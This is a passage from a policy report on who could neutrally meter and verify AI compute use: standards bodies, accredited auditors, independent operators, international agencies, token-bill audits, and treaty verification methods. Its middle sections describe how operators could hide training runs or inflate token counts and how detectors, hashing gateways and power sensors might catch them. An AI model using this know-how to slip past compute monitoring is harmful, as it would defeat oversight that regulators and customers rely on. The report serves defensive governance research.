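The test also has gaps. Its wording covers what the laboratory owns but not who owns the laboratory, although BIS, in explaining the rule, says more broadly that laboratories must be "free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers". The rule also doesn't limit how much of a laboratory's income can come from one exporter. The laboratory may be neutral between a chipmaker and its customer, but it must be American, so a Chinese regulator would have little reason to consider it neutral between the United States and China.

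### Four possible arrangements

A neutral body could take on anything from one of the five operating roles to most of them:

| Arrangement | Roles it would take | Roles it would leave to others | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Defines the unit | Reading, recording, checking and acting | Proposal |
| Accredited auditors | Check the record | Defining the unit, keeping the record and imposing penalties | Proposal; BIS has no accreditation system |
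| Independent operator | Takes the reading, keeps the record and directs work | Defining the unit and auditing the operator | Precedents in electricity; commercial routers do part of the job |
| International agency | Checks states' records and takes some readings | Setting limits and responding to breaches | Proposal |

### A standards body

CSET wants standards organisations to bring companies together and agree on how to count compute. It names the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineering association IEEE.

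CSET compares tracking compute use with financial accounting. Accountants follow common principles, so a company with accounts at several banks can combine them in one set of books. A company that rents chips from several clouds can't combine its usage reports as easily because they have no common format. Many available tools only estimate compute, and others work with only one vendor's products.

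A standard would remove much of the freedom to pick a convenient number, though it would not stop anyone from entering false data. If it set a default utilisation for each type of chip, a provider that could not measure utilisation would have to use the default or justify another figure. The standard could also settle whether idle hours count and how to treat 8-bit operations.

The standards body would also need help from the companies whose compute it wants to count. CSET suggests starting with large companies that already have internal tracking systems. These companies have the experience, but they also have a stake in how compute is defined. A company that trains mostly at 8 bits, for example, would benefit from a rule that counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. Governments have also chosen their own units. US export controls use TPP, the EU uses FLOP and China's computing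 network uses card-hours. To create a common standard, the body would have to convert between these units or persuade governments to change them.

### Accredited auditors

Aarne and Grunewald give the most detailed plan for neutral checkers in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. They propose that BIS accredit private, for-profit auditors and require importers of certain goods to hire one. BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of an export licence, or exempt a sale from licensing if an approved auditor oversees the goods.

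The proposal responds to a shortage of government inspectors. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide. Auditors would visit data centres at random, check the number of servers against the records and inspect a few servers closely. They would report suspected violations to BIS, which could penalise an auditor that did not carry out its approved plan.

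Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005% of the purchase price, which works out at about $3,000 per inspection. They consider this an upper bound because auditors would compete to find cheaper methods, but $3,000 seems low for a visit that might require international travel and a technical specialist.

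Possible auditors include the Big Four accounting firms and testing companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV. Aarne and Grunewald would also let manufacturers apply. A chipmaker that audited its own exports would fail BIS's test for laboratories, so the accreditation rules would need a similar restriction.

Avellar and Grunewald add a paperwork audit, in which an accredited auditor would confirm that an exporter had properly checked who owned a customer, where it would use the chips and for what purpose. The auditor would then file a standard report. A BIS system would compare these reports with licences and shipping records to find large customers for whom nobody had filed one. One weakness is that the scheme relies on exporters to flag the customers who cross the reporting threshold.

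None of this measures how much work the chips do. Aarne and Grunewald's auditors would mainly check who has the chips and whether they are still in a permitted place. In the provisioning audit, accredited auditors could receive the usage reports, but the cloud provider would measure the usage.

Financial auditors ask a company's bank to confirm its balance. Similarly, an auditor of compute could pick jobs at random from a provider's logs and ask the customers to confirm the hours. It could also compare the provider's declared capacity with the chipmaker's sales records. These checks would give the provisioning audit the outside evidence it lacks, though a company that trains models on its own chips has no customer to ask.

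Outside auditing has gained some political support, though for AI models rather than compute. In September 2026, President Trump and executives from major technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, participating companies commit to having an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their safeguards work. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method.

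### An independent operator: lessons from electricity and telephones

An independent operator would measure compute and decide where jobs run. CSET's proposal and Aarne and Grunewald's both leave job placement to others. The closest precedents come from older networks.

In much of the United States, independent organisations run the electricity grid. PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, decides which power plants run but owns neither plants nor transmission lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order 2000, issued in 1999, bars a regional operator, its employees and its non-stakeholder directors from having a financial interest in any market participant. It also bars any participant or class of participants from controlling the operator's decisions.

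Telephone numbers also have a neutral administrator, which allocates area codes and blocks of numbers to competing phone companies. Under Federal Communications Commission rules, the administrator may not be an affiliate of a telecoms provider, so neither may own 10% or more of the other. It may not get most of its revenue from any one provider, and it must be free from undue influence by parties with an interest in its decisions. In 1999 the administrator, then part of Lockheed Martin, moved to a separate company called Neustar because Lockheed's plans to expand in telecoms threatened the neutrality the rules require.

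The telephone rules fill two of the gaps in BIS's laboratory test by covering who owns the administrator and how much of its revenue comes from one customer. But the revenue limit could be hard to meet here, because a few companies own much of the world's AI compute. A specialist auditor could easily earn more than half of its income from one of them.

Jing, Zhang and Li conclude in *A Comparative Study on the Construction and Operation Models of Computing Power* (September 2026) that a computing network cannot simply copy the electricity or telephone model. Their reasons are that computing resources can be stored, tasks can move in time and place, and technical standards have not yet converged.

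Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and a failure in one place can cause blackouts elsewhere, so someone has to coordinate the whole grid. An idle chip-hour is lost for good, but if a data centre is full, its customers can usually wait or go to another provider. A collection of data centres therefore doesn't need a single operator in the way a shared grid does.

Telephone numbering is a better analogy for identifying machines than for directing work. Two subscribers cannot have the same number, so phone companies need a common register. Similarly, recording the same chip twice would make a national count inaccurate, which is one reason China's network has identifiers. But keeping a register doesn't require deciding who gets the next job.

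Jing and colleagues recommend unified measurement, layered operation, and closer coordination between computing, electricity and communication networks. This design allows for an independent operator but does not require one. The differences they identify support a common way of measuring compute more strongly than they support a single body to direct it.

### Commercial routers and exchanges

Private companies already route some AI requests. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lets developers use more than 400 models through one interface, and said in August 2026 that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day (OpenRouter, 2026). It therefore has an unusually broad record of how people use models from different companies. However, that record covers only requests that pass through OpenRouter, and it measures tokens rather than the operations that chips perform.

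OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how the company chooses among hosts of the same model. By default, it favours low prices while taking uptime into account, and customers can choose to rank hosts by speed instead. Publishing this rule makes favouritism easier to detect, but outsiders would need OpenRouter's records to confirm that the company follows it.

OpenRouter promises users "every model on equal footing", but its ownership makes its neutrality less clear. It sells access to Google's models and those of Google's competitors. Its May 2026 press release, *OpenRouter sammelt in einer von CapitalG angeführten Serie-B-Finanzierungsrunde 113 Millionen US-Dollar ein*, lists CapitalG, a growth fund of Google's parent company Alphabet, as the lead investor in a $113 million funding round. Nvidia's venture-capital arm also took part.

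These investments would not breach the wording of the laboratory test, because Alphabet and Nvidia own part of OpenRouter, not the other way round. But they are hard to reconcile with BIS's explanation that a laboratory must have no ties to suppliers. Under the telephone rules, they would be a breach if a supplier held 10% or more.

OpenRouter's ownership is also changing. In August it announced that it was joining the payments company Stripe, and said its product and its commitment to equal treatment would stay the same. A sale could reduce the influence of Alphabet and Nvidia, but Stripe's own customers include AI companies. OpenRouter's promise of equal treatment is weaker than the rules for grid operators and number administrators, because no regulator enforces it.

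The same test would apply to a compute exchange, which matches buyers and sellers of chip time. An exchange that owned chips could favour its own capacity, and one that belonged to a cloud provider could favour its parent. An exchange that charged a percentage of each sale would gain from higher prices. A flat fee per transaction would remove that incentive, though the exchange would still benefit from more trading.

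### An international agency

States that agreed to limit AI training would need someone to check that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Each data centre would keep a record of what its chips did. Verifiers would check the record and work out whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a prohibited training run.

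*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would use FLOP thresholds to limit training runs, track AI chips and verify how they are used. According to the paper, the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but advances in AI could make it less effective.

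"Sufficient" may mean that states would have to use blunt methods. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in a December 2026 blog post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. An agency set up now might start by confirming that machines were switched off, and only later measure what they did.

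The usual model for a neutral body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An article in Lawfare presents the agency's methods as a possible template for AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's verification tools for use on AI.

Treaty history is some evidence that an agency is suited to running meters. Uppsala University (2026) finds that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA has permanent cameras and seals at declared sites, and the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests has a network of 337 facilities. But states may create institutions for the treaties that need permanent equipment, so these figures don't show that institutions are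 better at monitoring.

An international agency would be neutral in a different sense from a testing laboratory. Member states fund the IAEA and sit on its board, so the parties it inspects also control it. Its independence depends partly on their conflicting interests, because if one country tries to weaken an inspection, its rivals have reasons to object. That protection would fail if the most powerful members all wanted low readings, for example because they had all exceeded a limit.

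Baker and colleagues would make use of these conflicting interests by having rival states jointly vet the devices that monitor chips and by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. However, requiring unanimous approval would let a violator block action against itself.

### Payment and capture

Someone has to pay the neutral body, and payment can compromise it. In Aarne and Grunewald's scheme, importers hire the auditors who inspect them. An auditor that finds many violations may lose customers to one that finds few. BIS's penalties and approval of audit plans are meant to counter this, but BIS would have to notice that an auditor was too lenient.

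Financial auditing has had the same conflict of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large fees for consulting. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted such consulting and created a board to oversee auditors of public companies. Companies fund the board through a compulsory levy, so they cannot withhold money after a critical inspection. Governments could fund compute audits through a similar levy and assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them.

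*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes less drastic protections for audits of AI companies. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People would have to wait before moving between industry and auditing. These measures would also suit auditors of compute, but waiting periods could make it hard to hire people who know how large clusters work, since most of them work for the companies under audit.

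The government can capture an auditor too. BIS can disqualify a laboratory for any reason, which lets it act quickly against a careless one but also gives laboratories a reason to please BIS. A compute auditor in the same position might hesitate to report that a company the government disliked was obeying the law. Published reasons for disqualification and a right of appeal would reduce that pressure.

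Accreditation would also require government staff. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and 6–14 people to run it. Because those staff would oversee the auditors instead of inspecting data centres themselves, their number would not have to grow in proportion to chip exports.

### A single target for attackers

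If one body kept detailed usage records from every cloud provider, a single breach could reveal the activities of the whole industry. Rival developers and foreign intelligence agencies would have reasons to attack the body. A small auditor might also have weaker security than the cloud providers whose records it held.

Most of the arrangements don't require one organization to hold every customer's records. A standards body needs no customer records. Auditors can inspect logs on the provider's premises and take away only the totals, and several firms can each cover part of the market. Baker and colleagues would verify only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips used for several months, which would leave out most customers.

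If the records were split up, however, auditors who each saw only one provider would miss a customer who rented from several. A central body could receive a short list of the largest customers and their totals while the detailed logs stayed where they were. The body would still be worth attacking, but a thief would get much less than if it held all the logs.

### No power to compel

A neutral body cannot force a company to open its records to inspection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that AI firms are reluctant to give auditors access to their models, but that more data or compute may make some audits possible without it. An auditor of compute starts in a better position because it can learn a lot from billing and power records without seeing the model.

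A neutral auditor would still need those records, and governments can supply the power to demand them. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security made an audit a condition of buying US chips, an importer could refuse only by giving up the chips. The auditor could remain a private company with no powers of its own. But this leverage is strongest before a sale and doesn't cover companies that use Chinese chips. The condition would also make the auditor part of US export enforcement, so it could lose the trust of other countries.

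An international agency has no government above it to enforce access. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in 2025 after Israeli and US attacks on its nuclear sites. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the situation there shows why a similar agency for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to require substantial political will and some participation from the inspected countries.

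A treaty can at least attach consequences to refusing inspection. Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a failure to cooperate as a violation in itself, and presume that it concealed a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The agency would then only have to report that inspectors could not get into a data centre, without proving what happened inside, and the other states would decide how to respond.

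## Can the count be checked, and can it be complete?

If outsiders can check a meter, it matters less who owns it. Even a company that would gain from a false reading can run the meter if others are likely to notice a false one. But the record also has to include every chip, because the readings can all be accurate and still leave out a third of a training run.

### Token bills

The problem is simplest for customers who pay to use a finished model. They usually pay by the token, and the company that bills them also counts the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives the provider a reason to report too many. A model can split the same text into tokens in several ways. If it writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much for the same word.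 Competition could make this worse, because a dishonest provider could advertise a lower price per token, win customers from honest rivals and make up the difference by reporting more tokens.

To find out how much a provider could gain by overreporting tokens, Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated a dishonest one. They ran open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families on 600 prompts from a popular chatbot-testing site, and wrote a program that split the same text into more tokens than the models had produced. They assumed that customers could see how likely the model was to choose each token, so an implausible split would arouse suspicion. Finding the longest plausible split is too hard to do efficiently in general, but the program only had to find a longer one than the original. With settings that let the model choose fairly unlikely tokens, it could overcharge customers of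 one small Llama model by up to 11.2%. Under two stricter settings, the most it could add was 1.8% and 0.28%.

The extra income could far exceed the cost of running the program. But the experiment did not examine any company's bills, so it shows only that a provider could overcharge without obvious signs.

Artola Velasco and colleagues would remove the incentive by charging for characters instead of tokens. Customers can count characters themselves, and the number stays the same however the provider splits the text. The provider's costs would still depend on the number of tokens, so its profit would vary between answers, but it could set the price to keep the same average margin.

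Charging by the character doesn't help with text that customers never see. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and most major providers charge for all of it but show customers only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes one request that used 2,624 hidden tokens, each charged at the same rate as the visible answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could add hidden tokens that do little to improve the answer. It calls for auditors to check, without seeing the full text, whether the total is reasonable and whether the hidden work contributed to the answer.

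### Auditing the token count

A trusted third party could look for a pattern of overcharging. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose a statistical test in which the auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts this from the number the provider reported. It combines the differences in a running score, which starts at 1:

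**new score = old score × (1 + λ × excess tokens)**

where λ sets how strongly the score reacts to each answer. If λ is 0.02 and the provider reports five tokens too many every time, the score grows by 10% per answer and passes 20 after 32 answers. At that point, the auditor flags the provider as dishonest. An honest provider's differences average out to zero, so its score has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever getting that high.

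In experiments, the test detected dishonest reporting within about 70 answers and wrongly flagged honest providers less than 5% of the time. But the auditor needs the model's token probabilities. It can get these by running its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but the owner of a proprietary model would have to grant access. The test also checks only for false splits of visible text.

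*CoIn* (2025) describes an audit for hidden reasoning. A trusted auditor uses mathematical fingerprints of the hidden tokens to check how many there are and whether they are relevant to the answer. In experiments, the audit detected inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three audits, including CoIn and the statistical test. They concluded that an audit cannot establish the true count if its evidence comes from the provider, and called for attested hardware, cryptographic proofs or re-execution by a third party.

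### Evidence from real bills

There is much less evidence about what providers actually do. In *AI Observability for Developer Productivity Tools* (2026), the token counts returned with 40 requests to Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini matched the bills exactly. But each company supplied both its token counts and its bills, so both could be wrong by the same amount.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten gateways, which are model marketplaces like OpenRouter. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more.

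Some customers therefore pay more than the published price, although the test doesn't show why. It also does little to check the token counts, because Lin and colleagues calculated the expected bills from the gateways' own counts. One gateway that passed the test reported about 365,000 output tokens for prompts that produced about 201,000 on the official service. The gateway may have returned longer answers, used a different model or miscounted, and its bill would have passed in each case.

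Customers may not get the model they pay for. Lin and colleagues trained software to recognise models from their answers. It identified 98% of the official service's answers as GPT-4o, but only 47% of those from one gateway, which may have been substituting another model. Substitution would also make compute estimates based on token counts unreliable, because a smaller model uses less compute per token.

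### Signed receipts

A bill becomes harder to check when a request passes through several companies. An AI agent may call a model many times for one task, and a broker may choose which provider handles each call. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype billing system for this situation. Every call gets its own identifier, and the companies on both sides of each handover sign a record of it. An auditor then matches the calls that providers accepted one to one with the receipts on the bill. If a broker charges twice for one call and leaves out another, the match fails, even though each receipt may be genuine and the sum correct.

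A signed count can still be false, because the signature only proves who reported it. To prove the count is true, the provider would have to run the model in protected hardware that attests to the result, or produce a cryptographic proof of the computation. With signed receipts alone, the prototype kept at least 94% of an ordinary system's speed and spent 54–66 milliseconds per request on work other than running the model. In one set of tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries.

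Producing proofs takes longer. In a separate test with eight calls, the system took 1.2 seconds when it produced limited proofs immediately and less than 9 milliseconds when it postponed them until an audit. If audits are rare, a provider could offer proofs without slowing most requests. Customers would still depend on providers to adopt the system, and a provider that benefits from vague bills has little reason to adopt it unless customers or regulators insist.

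### When the operator wants a low figure

Retail customers want to catch an overcharge, but a developer near a legal threshold has no such reason to correct a count that is too low. States that had agreed to limit AI training could not simply trust each other's figures either. When a declaration of compute use can't be taken on trust, researchers call the party that makes it the prover and the party that checks it the verifier.

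Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that a verifier could use. Security features in the chips could log what the chips do. Devices outside the chips could tap the data that passes between them, and other devices could measure physical signals such as power. The remaining sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Because the six are largely independent, a prover that defeated one would still face the others. Whistleblowing and interviews need the least preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they stay loyal. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

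In compute accounting, the verifier would subtract the declared jobs it had confirmed from the data centre's total compute, estimated with power meters or similar sensors. The remainder limits how much undeclared work the site could have done. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the verifier can account for 6.5 million. Even at their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the other 700,000 chip-hours, a quarter of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The verifier can therefore rule out a hidden 16-bit run above the threshold in that month. If the same gap recurred every month, it would reach the threshold after a little over four months, and the verifier could no longer rule out such a run over the whole period.

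This kind of accounting is still only a design. Researchers need better ways to predict how efficiently a job could run and how much power it should draw, since an inefficient job uses more chip-hours than an efficient one. They also need suitable sensors and server enclosures that reveal tampering.

### Re-running declared work

The verifier can confirm a declared job by repeating part of it and checking whether the results match. The developer would not want to hand over its code and model for this, and the verifier could not trust a test on the developer's own machines. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, therefore propose using a separate cluster that both the developer and the verifier consider secure. The verifier would learn whether the results matched without seeing the code or data.

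A random sample is enough to deter widespread lying. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, then

**chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If 1% of a prover's records are false, a verifier needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of catching it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that if 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, regardless of the total number of records.

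The formula treats all records alike, but a month-long training run and a one-line chatbot answer might each be a single record. The sample would have to favour jobs that used more chip-hours. Otherwise the verifier could check thousands of short answers and miss the training run.

Re-running is also difficult in practice. The same AI computation can give slightly different results each time, so the two sides have to agree on how close a match must be. They would also have to build the trusted cluster, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A perfect match would show that the declared job was genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else.

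### A gateway around the data centre

In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a way to record everything that enters and leaves a data centre. All data would pass through a secure gateway, which would compute a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, and nobody can work out the data from the hash alone.

The verifier would keep the hashes and the prover would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick some of the hashes and require the prover to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would re-run the work and check that it gave the recorded results. The prover could not substitute false data at that point, because it would not match the hashes.

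An optical splitter copies the signal on its way to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that the signal contains only hashes. The design therefore does not require a processor that both sides trust, an important advantage because it is very hard to prove that a chip has no hidden flaws. The gateway would also remove several ways to hide messages in the traffic.

The gateway monitors the flow of information and does not count FLOP. It would not directly stop an undeclared training run, but it should make the results hard to get out. Inspectors would still have to check that no data left by another route, and the gateway would not help find secret data centres. The developer would have to store the data for as long as an agreement required, which could be expensive for a busy service.

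Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, not test results from a working device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap enough to try before any state commits to a treaty.

### Telling training from other work

A verifier may be able to classify workloads even if it cannot read the developer's code. The physical signals a chip gives off could help, because an outsider can measure them without relying on the operator's software.

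Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. During this time, the chip trained a small 168-million-parameter model, ran inference with it, did other computing, or sat idle. Kimpson then gave detection software examples of only the declared work, which was inference and idling, and had it flag anything different. The verifier therefore does not need to anticipate how an operator might disguise training.

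The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test on a separate day's recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are strong, but the test was very small. Only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours was inference, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip remains uncertain. At a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor, even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour. The disguises in the test also did not adapt to the detector, though a determined state's might. And the method depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work, which inspectors would have to supervise over several sessions.

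An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared. The software reacted to other kinds of computing as well as to training, and it did not estimate how many operations the chip performed. However, Kimpson reports earlier research showing that power readings put a much tighter limit on hidden compute when the verifier can also re-run the declared work. A verifier would therefore do better to combine the two methods.

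Other researchers have trained software on labelled examples of training and inference. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used current readings to recognise training with 97% accuracy on types of model absent from those examples. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% with readings from the chips, across nine types of GPU. Detection remained high against most disguises but fell to 43% in one case. These methods may be good enough for a cloud provider to spot ordinary customers who misdescribe their work, but a treaty would need something more reliable.

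Scher and Thiergart also expect classification from power and similar signals to be difficult against a well-resourced state, although temporary access to the code would help. They see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. If 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group, they could still run models that answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would then have to check the network equipment instead of interpreting signals from every chip.

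### Customers with several providers

Even a perfect check at one data centre reveals only what happened there. The month-long run on 10,000 H100s comes to about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. What an outsider sees depends on where the chips are and who reports on them:

| Where the developer gets its chips | Who adds up the reports | Largest total on record |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud provider | The provider | 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
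| Three providers, a third each | Nobody | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Three providers, a third each | A shared register | 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Two providers and its own data centre, a third each | A shared register of cloud customers | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Without a register, no one could tell from three accurate reports that the run had crossed the threshold. Training across distant sites is slower than training in one place, but Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods could let several sites with about 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. They think developers would be more likely to try this if an international agreement banned such runs.

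Besides a common unit and reporting period, a register would need a consistent way to identify customers, so that two subsidiaries of one company appeared as one customer. If one provider rented capacity from another and resold it, the register would have to link the two entries, or its total would count the same chip-hours twice.

The register would not need to include most customers. If providers reported only customers who used at least 10²⁴ FLOP, the register would still receive at least one report about any run of 10²⁵ FLOP split among fewer than ten providers. The register's operator could then ask the other providers about that customer.

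The register's figure would be a total, so it would not show whether the customer had trained one large model or several smaller ones. Someone would still have to ask the developer and check the answer.

### Developers that own their data centres

A register of cloud customers leaves out work that companies such as Google and Meta do on their own machines, because no outside provider can report it. A government can require these companies to report their own use, but nobody else's records would automatically confirm what they report.

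The number of chips at least limits how much computing a developer could have done. Suppose a developer rents two-thirds of the 10,000 H100s and owns the rest. Its own 3,333 chips can perform at most about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month of 16-bit work. Added to the 6.9 × 10²⁴ that the cloud providers reported, that could put the developer well past the EU threshold. An inspector would not know whether the developer had crossed it, but would have a reason to ask for logs and power records.

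Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracking chips outside the United States with a central register of serial numbers and owners. BIS could pick chips from it at random and give their owners 24–48 hours to ship them to an approved place, such as a US embassy, where officials would check them and send them back. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective. It would confirm that an owner still had a chip, but not how the owner used it. Existing export records can't replace the register because they total past shipments and don't show what each site holds today. A register of chips inside the United States would need a separate legal basis.

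Google also designs some of its own chips, so there may be no sale to record. Inspectors could start at the factories that make these chips. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make advanced chips and partly because several ordinary-looking sites could work together.

### Which operator does best, and how to test it

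The best operator depends on what needs checking:

| What needs checking | Best-placed operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chip-hours | Cloud provider, with the customer's logs as a check | Both may want a low figure |
| Tokens billed | Neutral auditor | Needs evidence that the AI company does not control |
| Whether chips did the declared work | Neutral inspectors with their own sensors | Nobody has shown that the methods work at scale |
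| A customer's total across providers | Government, or a neutral register with legal powers behind it | Misses sites that nobody reports |
| Use of a developer's own data centre | Neutral inspectors, with the chipmaker's sales records | Needs legal access, and some developers design their own chips |

An auditor could cheaply check whether some companies overcharge for tokens. It could buy access to the same open-weight model from ten companies through ordinary accounts, collect 70 answers from each, and use its own copy of the model to test the reported token counts. The results would not apply to companies that keep their models secret, but they would provide evidence about real token counts, which existing studies lack.

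A trial of compute accounting needs a training run of known size. Training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could do this in three days, or 72,000 chip-hours. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the run would cost about $360,000. The developer could do a third of the training at each of two cloud providers and the rest in its own data centre, adding some undeclared jobs at random times.

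The cloud providers, the chipmaker and a neutral auditor would each estimate the total and look for the undeclared jobs, without seeing one another's results. The organisers would then compare how far off each estimate was, what share of the undeclared jobs each party found and how many false alarms each raised. If the auditor came within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows and found nearly all the undeclared jobs, regulators could let the providers run the meters and rely on audits. If only the companies that owned the machines came close, regulators would have to be much more careful about who ran the meters, because they would have no reliable way to catch an operator that lied.

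## What the meter reveals, and to whom

Most ways of checking a compute count require looking more closely at a developer's work. Billing requires knowing only how many chips were used and for how long. To confirm that the chips were answering users' questions rather than training a new model, an inspector may need power readings, traffic records or part of the code. These records can expose trade secrets and personal data, so the choice of operator depends partly on whom customers can trust with them.

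### From names to model weights

| Level | Examples | What an outsider could learn | Purposes that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names of the company, its owners and users; payment details | Who rents compute, and from where | Know-your-customer checks, export controls, tracing a developer after an accident |
| Chip-hours | Type of chip, hours rented | What the customer spends, and roughly how much compute it uses | Billing, training thresholds, caps on sales |
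| Hardware arrangement | Number of chips, and the links between them | The largest job the customer could run | Capacity limits, finding customers who could train a frontier model |
| Activity and traffic | Power draw, utilisation, data moving between machines | When a training run starts and ends, and perhaps the type of model | Telling training from inference |
| Content | Code, training data, model weights | The model itself, and how to rebuild it | Checking what data a developer used, or whether it ran a safety test |

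The order is approximate. Identity comes first because providers already have it and few companies mind others knowing that they rent compute, but it is also the level that most directly exposes individuals. The EU's data-protection law covers people, not companies, so it applies to a list of directors but not to a company's total chip-hours. Identity also makes every other record more revealing, since no one can tie a figure of 7.2 million chip-hours to a particular company without a name. National statistics on compute use need chip-hours but not names.

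Readings of activity can also reveal content. Heim and colleagues warn that analysing some machine-level readings could expose details of a customer's data. They cite research in which software used such readings to distinguish ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves under uniform conditions, so the software might do worse in a real data centre. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects mostly machine-level readings, including temperature, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

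### What a rival could infer

Suppose a rival learns that a developer ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The rival can put this total into the formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens. If it assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, it gets about 290 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens. Assuming 100 tokens per parameter instead gives about 130 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The rival can't be sure that all the hours went into one model, but it has a rough range for figures that many developers keep secret.

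Activity records could also hint at when a developer will release a model. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little internet traffic. If that pattern ended and the customer's internet traffic began to rise, a rival might guess that a new model was close to release. The records would be much less useful to rivals a year later, so delaying publication would protect developers without much hindering researchers who study long-term trends.

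Even a site's power capacity can reveal a customer's size. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia reallocated 68.4 megawatts after ending the company's contract in April. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that capacity could power nearly 50,000 of them.

Some cloud providers already hold usage records for AI developers they compete with. Anthropic uses Google's cloud, and Google, which builds competing models, must know how many chip-hours Anthropic uses to bill it. A contract can forbid Google to use the information for anything else, but Anthropic would struggle to detect a breach. Heim and colleagues found that providers also share some customer records with other companies for fraud prevention, credit checks and marketing. The November 2026 US rule requires suppliers to obtain ownership information, some of which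 could reach a chipmaker that runs its own cloud service.

### When monitoring becomes a search

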